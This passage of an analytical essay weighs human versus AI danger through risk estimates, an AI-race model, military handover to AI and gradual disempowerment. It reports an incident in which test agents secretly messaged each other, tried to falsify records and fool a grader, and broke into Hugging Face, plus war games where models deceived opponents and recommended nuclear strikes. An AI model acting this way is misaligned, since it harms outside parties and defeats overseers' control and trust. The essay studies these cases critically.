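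Individual estimates vary much more. Hadshar lists one that puts extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%, 20,000 times smaller than Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* argues that the real risk could be orders of magnitude below his figure, and questions whether he implies more precision than he has. Ord says he usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten. His ranking of AI above nuclear war could survive quite large errors because his estimates for the two differ by a factor of a hundred, while the superforecasters' differ by only a factor of five.

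Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers led to headlines in January 2024 about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed the result. Publishing machine learning research doesn't make someone an expert on how civilizations end. People who study AI risk professionally know the arguments better, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried.

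The answers also depend on what people expect AI to become. Among superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. When they were asked to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labor, the median rose to 1%. Their lower estimate therefore partly reflected doubt that such AI would arrive by 2070, which wouldn't reassure anyone who already expects it.

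Better forecasts still wouldn't entirely settle whether people are the greater danger, because the categories overlap. Samotsvety counts an AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war under AI, under biological weapons and under war. Franzen fears this kind of event most, and listing risks by cause doesn't show whether to attribute it to people or to AI.

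## When AI does harm, are people or the machine to blame?

Blame for harm belongs to whoever could and should have acted differently. If a government uses an AI to invent a virus and releases it in a war, that includes the people who started the war, built the AI and gave the order. The AI is still a danger if it is likely to hurt people, just as an escaped tiger is dangerous even when a zookeeper is to blame for leaving its cage open.

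To separate what people and AI each contributed to some harm, we can ask two questions:

- Would it have happened with the same AI and wiser people?
- Would it have happened with the same people and a benevolent AI?

If wiser people would have prevented the harm, and so would an AI that cared about us, then the harm depended on both people's lack of wisdom and the AI's indifference. In that case, it makes little sense to ask which was the main cause.

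Suppose wiser people would have prevented 90 out of 100 AI disasters, and a benevolent AI would have prevented 80. Then human folly caused 90% of the disasters and AI caused 80%. The figures add up to more than 100% because at least 70 of the disasters required both human folly and an AI that wasn't benevolent. So AI may cause nearly all the harm even if people do too.

"Wiser" needs some limit, though. If wiser people would never build the AI, they would prevent every harm it does, and the question is useless. We wouldn't blame engineers for a bridge collapse just because they could have chosen not to build the bridge. The wiser people we imagine should therefore still build and use the AI, but with as much care and goodwill as the best real people have. Likewise, the benevolent AI we imagine should have the same abilities as the real one.

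Yudkowsky and Soares believe that even careful, well-meaning builders using today's methods would produce an AI that kills everyone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish misaligned AI, harmful use, failures within organizations and competition between them, and point out that these needn't have the same causes or remedies.

### Misuse

Suppose an angry man wants to make a deadly virus but doesn't know how, and an AI tells him. This wouldn't have happened if the man had been wise enough not to ask, or if the AI had been benevolent enough to refuse.

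If a man uses AI to plan a biological attack, the AI matters only if he couldn't have managed without it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, cite two early studies in which people planning a mock biological attack did no significantly better with a language model than with the internet alone. In such a case, a benevolent AI's refusal would have made no difference. The paper also cites newer tests by AI companies in which models had begun to help. A benevolent AI could still help the man by mistake, for example if he convinced it that he was developing a vaccine.

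Even when a harm requires both a person and an AI, one may be much easier to change than the other. If an AI has a billion users and one in ten million wants to kill on a large scale, there are 100 such people. A change to the AI would affect all of them, while making the average user wiser might not reach any.

### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of the kind of race Gawdat describes, in which every team makes its best available choice and the result may still be terrible.

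In their model, each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

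Two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1 both start at total safety, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, which raises its expected payoff by 0.01. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams lower their safety.

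They go on cutting until both reach *s* = 0.5. An extra percentage point of winning is then worth only 0.005, because half of all victories end in disaster, and this no longer exceeds the cost. In general, the teams stop at

*s = μ / (e · n)*

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| | Full enmity (*e* = 1) | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
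| **Two teams** | 50% | 0% |
| **Five teams** | 80% | 60% |

If the two full enemies had both taken every safety precaution, each would have had a 50% chance of building a successful AI. Because they raced, each has a 25% chance. Neither made a mistake, but to do better they would have needed to hate each other less or been able to make and keep a deal.

A benevolent AI would also have saved them. The model assumes that an AI built in a hurry may be disastrous. If every AI turned out benevolent no matter how carelessly people built it, skipping precautions would do no harm.

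Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. If the two full enemies know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. A team takes more chances when it knows it is weak, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. AI companies now publish test scores for most new models, which may push them toward the riskier case, though nobody knows how close any of them is to superintelligence.

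These percentages aren't forecasts. Real teams disagree about how dangerous a shortcut is, and the team that most underestimates the danger will probably cut the most corners. Adding teams can even lower the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak and desperate team.

In this model, the losers do nothing to stop the winner from building its AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that a nuclear power would accept this. They see three dangers for the United States in racing China: China might win, the race might start a war, and both countries might lose control of the AI.

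Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so each side might think it would win a war. If one country's AI seemed to be improving itself very quickly, the other might attack rather than wait until it was helpless. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons this might not happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country would lightly attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

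In such a war, making the AI benevolent might not help, because the attackers couldn't be sure it was benevolent and an unfinished AI couldn't stop them. People who blame human conflict should emphasize this sort of harm, because it could happen even if they are right that superintelligence would be kind.

Rendall and colleagues aren't convinced that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence yet. They see little public evidence that China is trying to get there first, and the United States has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and talk like that could persuade China to start racing.

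Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should race so that it could later use part of its lead to work on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* gives him some support. When everyone's capabilities are public and *e* = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is 0.8 ahead takes 0.8 of the possible precautions. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might try to stop America from gaining such a lead, and that an American government might not use the lead for safety.

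### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent here is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools.) Nobody had told the agents to break in.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to find out why they did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is the Redwood researcher who estimated deaths from a takeover. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning.

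OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises from a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and retrieve a secret code. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. But an estimated 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended, and agents given one of these often looked for a way to cheat.

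Some agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the exercises. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automatic grader would check the records of their work and disqualify them.

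They spent the next few days trying to fool this grader. They worked on ways to falsify their own records, and some persuaded others to give up their chances of passing in order to learn more about the grader. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to find out how the grader worked, not to steal answers.

As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a grader that read the records, so the agents could have had perfect scores just by handing in the codes. Hundreds of them attacked an outside company to get around such a grader.

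The agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the cheating effort and were generally inclined to help other agents. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the attacker "wasn't trying to break things" and had only simulated its destructive commands. This restraint suggests that the attacker wasn't bent on destruction, but the break-in itself suggests that it didn't care about the people at Hugging Face.

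People at OpenAI had made many mistakes by then. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company knew in late May that models in testing were using a flaw to reach the open internet. On 27 June another monitoring alert led to the discovery of agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

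After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the system that the agents had been misusing, and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were leaving each other messages again the next day. OpenAI didn't know that the agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Wiser people would very probably have prevented the break-in by stopping the tests in June, leaving out the impossible exercises or securing the system properly. Benevolent agents would also have prevented it, even if the people had made the same mistakes. At least one agent had the chance to take part but reasoned that the activity was malicious and stayed out, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. If all the agents had done the same, OpenAI's mistakes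 would not have harmed Hugging Face. The agents didn't even need to be benevolent, since following their instructions would have been enough.

Observers have tended to pick one cause. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* blamed the incident on failed safeguards and reported no sign that rogue agents were about to take over. The blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* said OpenAI was wrong to think the problem is mostly prosaic.

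OpenAI has some evidence for the prosaic view. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI found models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven. That few might never have started the attack, since the agents depended so heavily on each other, though more capable agents might need less help.

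Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine how the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which excluded the agents' training, and could remove non-public information from the report. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

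METR wants independent investigators to have much deeper access next time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says this could include experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. Such experiments might show that particular choices people made in training caused the agents' willingness to attack, which would mean that people had made the agents dangerous.

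Many of the agents in the break-in stopped running on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The break-in shows that present AI systems can do serious harm that nobody asked for, but it doesn't show that they could resist a determined effort to stop them.

### Would a more obedient AI be safer?

Agents that did exactly what OpenAI told them wouldn't have attacked Hugging Face, but equally skilled and obedient agents would attack it for anyone who told them to.

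Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this problem will get much worse with AI that outperforms people at almost all thinking. If such an AI is misaligned, it may take over. If it's aligned with a small group, that group may use it to dominate everybody else. A would-be dictator, like the tyrant with his drones, needs an AI that obeys, so developers who make AI reliable may also be helping him.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that aligning an AI with everyone would in principle prevent people from using it against others. In practice, its developers can retrain it to serve themselves, or a government can force them to retrain it. Users also find ways around its training, and a little further training can remove its safeguards.

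They argue that many current methods therefore make misuse easier. Training a model to be helpful and honest also makes it more useful to a poisoner. Training it to be harmless makes misuse harder, but people can undo that training. Many safety researchers want AI to accept correction so that people can fix a bad goal, but whoever gains control of such an AI can also give it a worse goal.

An AI that stays loyal to the goals its owners had when they built it may become misaligned when they change their minds. An AI that follows every change of mind avoids this problem but is more useful to an owner who turns malicious. Del Pinal and colleagues found a similar trade-off between their virtuous and subordinate models.

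Alignment can be worth the effort even if it raises some risks while lowering others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method cuts the risk of takeover from 10% to 4% but raises the risk of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 6%. The total risk falls from about 13% to about 10%, so the method is worth using, though it reduces total risk by less than it reduces the risk of takeover.

Some methods may reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest work on robustness, which aims to keep an AI's behavior stable in unusual situations or when people try to trick it. But if the AI's goals are already bad, robustness could make them harder to correct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more confident in measures aimed at companies and governments, such as outside risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, customer identity checks, and anything that weakens the race. Checking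 an AI for signs of misalignment, for example, doesn't make it more useful to a dictator.

### Should development slow down?

People who blame humans will probably want better security, stricter rules for companies and closer checks on users, while those who blame the machine will want better alignment, or no superintelligence until there is a reliable way to align it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* promises measures of both kinds, including stronger security, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and changes to training. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers said better security alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

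If a disaster requires both careless people and a dangerous AI, fixing either problem is enough to prevent it, and working on both helps in case one effort fails. If better training prevents 90% of attempted attacks and better security stops 90% of the rest, only 1% of the original number succeed. This assumes that the two safeguards don't fail together, but a company in a hurry may neglect both.

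This is a good argument for slowing down, whichever diagnosis is right. A slower pace would give OpenAI's staff more time to investigate an alert and researchers more time to learn how to make an AI care about people. In 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace and Ansari called for a pause, and either would provide some of that time. Others want an international moratorium.

The most common objection is that rivals won't slow down. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss a team that becomes more careful by itself, but we can calculate the effect from their assumptions. In the earlier example, two full enemies are each at half safety, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one moves to total safety and the other doesn't change, the careful team wins only one race in eight. The risk therefore falls only to about 44%, which is roughly what opponents of a unilateral slowdown fear.

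But the other team now has a comfortable lead, so it can take more precautions. Its best choice is to raise its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. The risk of disaster then falls to about 12%, and even the careful team's chance of building a successful AI rises from 25% to 33%. This works only if the other team understands how dangerous its own shortcuts are and believes that its rival really has slowed down. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary would take the lead without adding precautions.

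An agreement between the rivals would do better, since the model has no risk of disaster when both teams choose total safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would be easy to enforce. Countries might refuse the required inspections, and better algorithms could eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers. A pause could also leave the most advanced AI in the hands of the few companies that already have it, which would worry anyone who agrees with LeCun about centralized control. And if the sceptic in Persuasion is right that AI will prevent more disasters than it causes, delay would lead to more deaths.

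Rendall and colleagues put more hope in countries working together on alignment, or at least sharing what they learn. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. No country would gain from a rival losing control of a superintelligence. But the argument of *Misalignment or misuse?*, written by two of the same three researchers, implies that a government that received better alignment methods could also use them to make its AI more obedient when used in war or against its own people.

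## Would putting AI in charge end human conflict?

Rendall and colleagues hope that rival governments will cooperate before anyone builds a superintelligence. Gawdat instead expects the race between them to end with each side giving AI command of its forces because it would otherwise lose a war. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that "when we fully hand over to AI, that's going to be our salvation."

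### The second dilemma

Gawdat gives his reasons most fully in the interview with Info-Tech Research Group. When one law firm starts using AI, he says, its competitors have to use it too or become irrelevant. He expects the same of armies. If one side's generals have better AI for planning or autonomous weapons, they will use it, the other side's generals will use theirs, and countries without it will have to join a side. Once an AI controls one side's missiles, he argues, the other side can't respond without an AI of its own, and human generals no longer make the decisions. Gawdat calls this handover to AI the "second dilemma", the first being the arms race that leads to it.

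He then imagines a general who orders his AI army to kill a million people. The AI asks why he is so stupid, since it can talk to the enemy's AI "in a microsecond" and spare everyone the madness. The argument comes to this:

1. Whoever has better military AI will use it, and rivals will have to follow.
2. AI acts so much faster than people that any side with people in command will lose.
3. So every side will hand command to AI.
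4. A superior intelligence avoids waste, and war is wasteful.
5. So the AIs will settle disputes instead of fighting over them.

Speed matters much less when a government is deciding whether to go to war than when a warship has seconds to shoot down a missile. A country with nuclear submarines hidden at sea can take a day to think about an attack and still retaliate, so its enemy gains little by thinking faster. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But none of them can easily prove to the others that it is keeping this promise, and people could lose control without anyone openly breaking it. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues,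 2024) warns that officials who rely on an AI's advice may start to follow it with little thought, which would leave the AI in charge in practice.

Gawdat bases the fourth step on physics. He says the universe tends toward disorder and the role of intelligence is to restore order. In his view, the most intelligent beings do this as efficiently as possible, without wasting resources or lives. But efficiency means reaching a goal with little waste, and whether a lost life counts as waste depends on the goal. If an AI's only goal is to win, the most efficient plan might be a surprise attack that destroys every enemy missile in ten minutes.

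The AI in Gawdat's story also disobeys its general. A general who has the choice will probably pick an AI that obeys over one that refuses to kill, and being in a race makes that more likely. Gawdat worries that capitalists will hear his prediction and "change the tactics", but he thinks the outcome is inevitable even if they do.

An obedient AI might still prevent a war by finding a deal that its general preferred to fighting. That would work if generals fight because they are not intelligent enough to see such deals.

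### Why would rational leaders fight?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states with fully rational leaders would ever fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some deal that both sides prefer to it.

Suppose countries A and B both want a territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and the war does 10 worth of damage to each side. On average, A gets 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and B gets 40 − 10 = 30. Both are therefore better off with any deal that gives A more than 50 and B more than 30, which means A gets between 50 and 70. This range is 20 wide because war would do 20 worth of damage in total.

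(This assumes that they can divide the territory, or that one can pay the other for it, and that neither enjoys a gamble.)

Gawdat is right that both sides usually lose something by fighting, but they can fail to reach a deal that would avoid the fight for reasons other than stupidity.

One reason is that B may not know how strong A is. Suppose B thinks there is a 75% chance that A is weak, with only a 40% chance of winning, and a 25% chance that A is strong, with a 60% chance of winning. A weak A expects 30 from war and will settle for that, while a strong A will settle for nothing less than 50. If B offers 50, A accepts whether it is weak or strong, and B keeps 50. If B offers 30, a weak A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights, which leaves B with 30 on average. The lower offer is worth

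*0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60*

to B, which is more than the 50 it could have for certain. So B makes the lower offer and accepts a one in four chance of war.

If A is strong, it can't prevent this just by saying so, because a weak A would say the same. A may also not want to prove its strength. If its advantage is a secret flaw in B's computer systems, B will fix the flaw as soon as A reveals it.

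Even if both sides know everything, they may be unable to make promises that hold. Suppose that the territory yields 100 a year for ten years, and that the winner of a war keeps everything it yields from then on. A would have a 60% chance of winning this year, but new weapons will raise that to 90% from next year. By fighting now, B would get

*0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390*

on average, and A would get 590. If A promised B 40 a year, B would get 400 and A would get 600, so both would be better off than if they fought.

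But A would have no reason to keep the promise. Next year it could get

*0.9 × 900 − 10 = 800*

by fighting for the remaining nine years, while keeping its word would bring it only 540. It would therefore demand at least 800, leaving B at most 100. Even if A gave B everything this year, B would end up with no more than 200 in all. So B attacks now, although both sides can see a deal that would be better for both. A country about to build superintelligence would be in A's position, which is why Rendall and colleagues fear that its rival might attack first.

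Real leaders also make many stupid mistakes, and some want wars that are bad for their countries. Gawdat says that lenders and the arms industry profit from war, and his podcast host, Steven Bartlett, suggested that leaders may be after status. Suppose that A's leader doesn't bear the cost of 10 and personally gains the equivalent of 15 from fighting. He then expects 75 from a war, but B will give up no more than 70, so no deal can satisfy both. This may explain some wars, but such a leader isn't stupid. He understands his own interests, and a cleverer adviser would only help him pursue them.

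### Which obstacles could AI remove?

AI could probably help most by preventing wars that start by mistake. An AI with better information might have corrected Savitsky, the Soviet submarine captain, in seconds. Two AIs that could share radar data might clear up a false alarm before any human read the first message.

Faster negotiation helps less when one side has a reason to lie. A weak country has as much reason to bluff through an AI as through an ambassador. A way to prove one fact without revealing others would help. Two governments could let an AI inspect their secret weapons sites and report only whether each has kept to an agreed limit. They could then delete the AI, whereas a human inspector would remember what he had seen. But each side would have to be sure that the AI had no hidden loyalty to the other, and nobody can yet check a large AI model that thoroughly.

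AI may also create more secrets than it uncovers. Countries can't count a rival's AI capabilities as they count its missiles, so they might not notice if the rival gained a large advantage by improving its software, or they might imagine an advantage that doesn't exist.

Promises could also become easier to trust. If two AIs could read and understand each other's programs, each might be able to confirm that the other would keep its promises, which no human leader can prove. But a government could install a different program the day after signing an agreement, or show its rival one program and put another in command. AI could also cause more of the sudden shifts in power that make promises hard to keep. In the ten-year example, B would have accepted 40 a year if A hadn't been about to become so much stronger.

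The two countries could solve the problem of trust by giving all their weapons to one AI that neither could replace, which would leave them nothing to fight with. But the peace would come from having a single armed authority, and a fairly unintelligent one might keep it almost as well. Both countries would also have to trust the AI for as long as it held the weapons.

### How language models have played at war

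Nobody has let AIs bargain over real armies, but several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary ones.

Rivera and colleagues ran an early test with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The models built up their armies in every scenario, including one in which nobody had attacked anyone. All five escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which developers hadn't yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, once explained a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." In the peaceful scenario, it used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, compared with about 0.2% for GPT-3.5.

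In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the peaceful version with a small model that they expected to be hard to restrain. When they told it to write down some thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if a sentence or two can make a model more peaceful, another could probably make it more warlike, and the government using the model would choose its instructions.

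In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both sides announced what they meant to do and chose what they would really do, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and its opponent couldn't tell it was an accident.

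The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Eight of the options were concessions, but no model chose one, even when it was losing. When a model made a nuclear threat or attack, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The models often predicted each other well, but they also used this ability to deceive. When little was at stake, Claude usually did what it had announced, which built trust. At the next level of escalation, 70% of its moves went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline because it held back so much. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them.

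Two AIs can escalate a conflict even when they are copies of the same model, which should make it easiest for them to settle their differences. In one game, two copies of Claude reached the nuclear options by the fourth turn, and one had beaten the other by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond signals such as nuclear alerts, so the result depended on the model.

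Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear move, and an accident escalated it into a full-scale attack.

Payne's game made peace difficult. In some scenarios, a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. The models could announce their intentions but couldn't make binding promises, so they faced Fearon's problem of promises that nobody can trust, and their intelligence didn't solve it. The results don't show what the models would have done if they could make binding agreements, or whether people would have done better in the same game.

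### Would an AI kill when it had no need to?

Gawdat's claim that intelligent machines won't waste lives has had a more direct test. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise Alpha, an imaginary country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had none and couldn't retaliate. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory. In one version Alpha would lose without it, and in another the two sides were level. In the third, Alpha was so far ahead that it would win anyway. These are the results for five of the models, with 30 trials of each version in English:

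| Model | Strikes when losing | Strikes when level | Strikes when already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| **Gemini Pro 3.1** | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek destroyed a helpless country every time, even though they had already won. One could defend the strike as good planning, because it removed any remaining doubt about the result.

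Thinking about the victims seems to have held Sonnet back. When Alpha was already winning, Sonnet mentioned civilians, genocide or the like in 13 of its 30 English answers, and recommended a strike in only one of those. It recommended a strike in 11 of the other 17. When Touchent asked the same question in Japanese, Sonnet never recommended a strike. Telling Sonnet to write out all its reasoning in English raised the share of answers recommending a strike from 40% to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese about the same English question produced 37%. A model whose advice depends this much on the language it works in doesn't seem ready to command an army.

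The models were playing what looked like a board game. They were told that their leaders expected to win, with no mention of people, so their choices may not show how they would treat real people. Still, the test is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence alone makes a model merciful. Whether a model showed mercy depended on whether it considered the victims in its reasoning, and some very capable models didn't.

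Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, with real countries in the leading role, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, though they chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% is arithmetic. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, the chance of at least one in a game would be

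*1 − 0.98<sup>31</sup> ≈ 0.47*

or almost half. A commander that is peaceful on nearly every occasion can still start a nuclear war if it stays in command long enough. The rest of the gap probably comes from the pressure of facing an opponent.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option on some tries but not others. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which could partly reflect real differences between the two countries' policies. Jensen and colleagues didn't ask human experts the same questions, so it isn't clear whether people would be more consistent.

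In the questions about arms control, the models could only accept or refuse an agreement, and Gemini and GLM, a Chinese model, refused about 70% of the time. But when Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of these questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Those answers were closer to what Gawdat hopes for and roughly in line with Fearon's argument.

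### AI as a mediator

People could let AI help them negotiate without putting it in charge. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement by reasoning together under fair conditions. People in small groups in Britain each wrote their opinion on a political question. The machine drafted statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticized that statement, and the machine revised it.

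In experiments with more than 5,700 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the exercise with a representative sample of the British public.

This is a modest success, and the disputes were easier than those that lead to war. People in the groups had no armies to hide and lost no territory by agreeing to a statement. The machine helped people who misunderstood each other or hadn't noticed how much they agreed on, but countries close to war may already understand each other well.

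A mediator in a real conflict could ask each side in private for its limit. In the first example, A would say it needs at least 50, B would say it will give up at most 70, and the mediator could propose 60. But even with an honest mediator, each side has a reason to exaggerate. If A expects the mediator to split the difference, it will do better by claiming to need 64, which moves the proposal to 67. If B also exaggerates and says it will give up no more than 58, the mediator will find no overlap and report that no deal exists.

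### Would a benevolent ruler be good for us?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even if a benevolent AI controlled every weapon on Earth and kept the peace, it would still be our master and we would be its pets. He relies on Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree if someone else could interfere in their lives at will, whether or not that ever happens. On this view, a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still a slave.

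Morgan Luck, another philosopher, replies that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad, and compares it with life under God. Many believers think an all-powerful being could overrule them at any moment, but they don't feel degraded by this, and most find it comforting.

Luck has a point about life under such a ruler. Someone whose children would otherwise have died in a war could reasonably accept a little domination in exchange for their lives. But believers usually think that God is good by nature and can't change. An AI would be good only because its training had gone well, and a little more training can change how today's models behave. If the AI did change, nobody would be able to remove it, so submitting to it would be much worse than submitting to a kind ruler people could leave.

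A benevolent ruler would also have to take sides. Suppose two peoples consider the same hill sacred, and each wants to build its own temple there. They understand each other, and neither is being stupid. The AI could stop them from killing each other, but it would still have to decide who gets the hill or whether they must share it. However fair its decision was, the conflict would remain, and the losers could never vote for a different government or persuade the next one to reverse it.

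People who govern themselves make many bad decisions, including decisions to go to war, but they can notice a mistake and change course. Many of them also value taking part in decisions for its own sake. A benevolent AI might understand this and leave most decisions to us. It would then mostly enforce rules, as a police force does, but it wouldn't be accountable to anyone.

People may hand control to AI gradually, without a single decision that they can debate. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that humans could permanently lose their influence this way, even if no AI seizes power. They call this gradual disempowerment. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want, and people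 have less power to make them do it. Each replacement can look sensible at the time. A government that gets most of its income from taxing AI companies might neglect its citizens, as some governments that live off oil already do.

Gawdat's second dilemma is a military example of the same process. No general wants to give up human control of war, but each hands over a little more control because his rivals have. He only needs to know whether the AI wins, so he doesn't first check whether it is benevolent.

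Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't prove that people must lose power. Voters still have power and could use it to pass laws that keep people in important positions or give them a lasting share of the wealth. AI advisers might help them notice what they are losing. A truly benevolent AI would look after people even if they were no longer useful to anyone. But after a complete handover, people would have only the AI's goodness to rely on, whereas until now they have had some protection because even a bad ruler has needed some of them.

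For that reason, it matters a great deal whether people can take back the power they give an AI. They could let an AI inspect weapons or mediate a dispute, and stop using it if it did badly. Command of an army is harder to take back, because if Gawdat is right about speed, no country could return to human generals unless its rivals did so at the same time.

The timing of a handover also matters. If the risk of nuclear war is 0.2% a year, and a good AI ruler would remove it, waiting ten years to hand over power adds about a 2% chance of war. Suppose, using a made-up number, that an AI put in charge today would have a 10% chance of turning out to be a bad ruler that nobody could remove. If a permanent bad ruler is at least as terrible as a nuclear war, waiting is worthwhile as long as ten more years of research would bring that chance below 8%. If the risk of war is 1% a year, waiting adds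 an almost 10% chance of war, and the research would have to remove nearly all the risk of a bad ruler to make up for it.

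## How can the hopeful and the fearful scenarios be compared?

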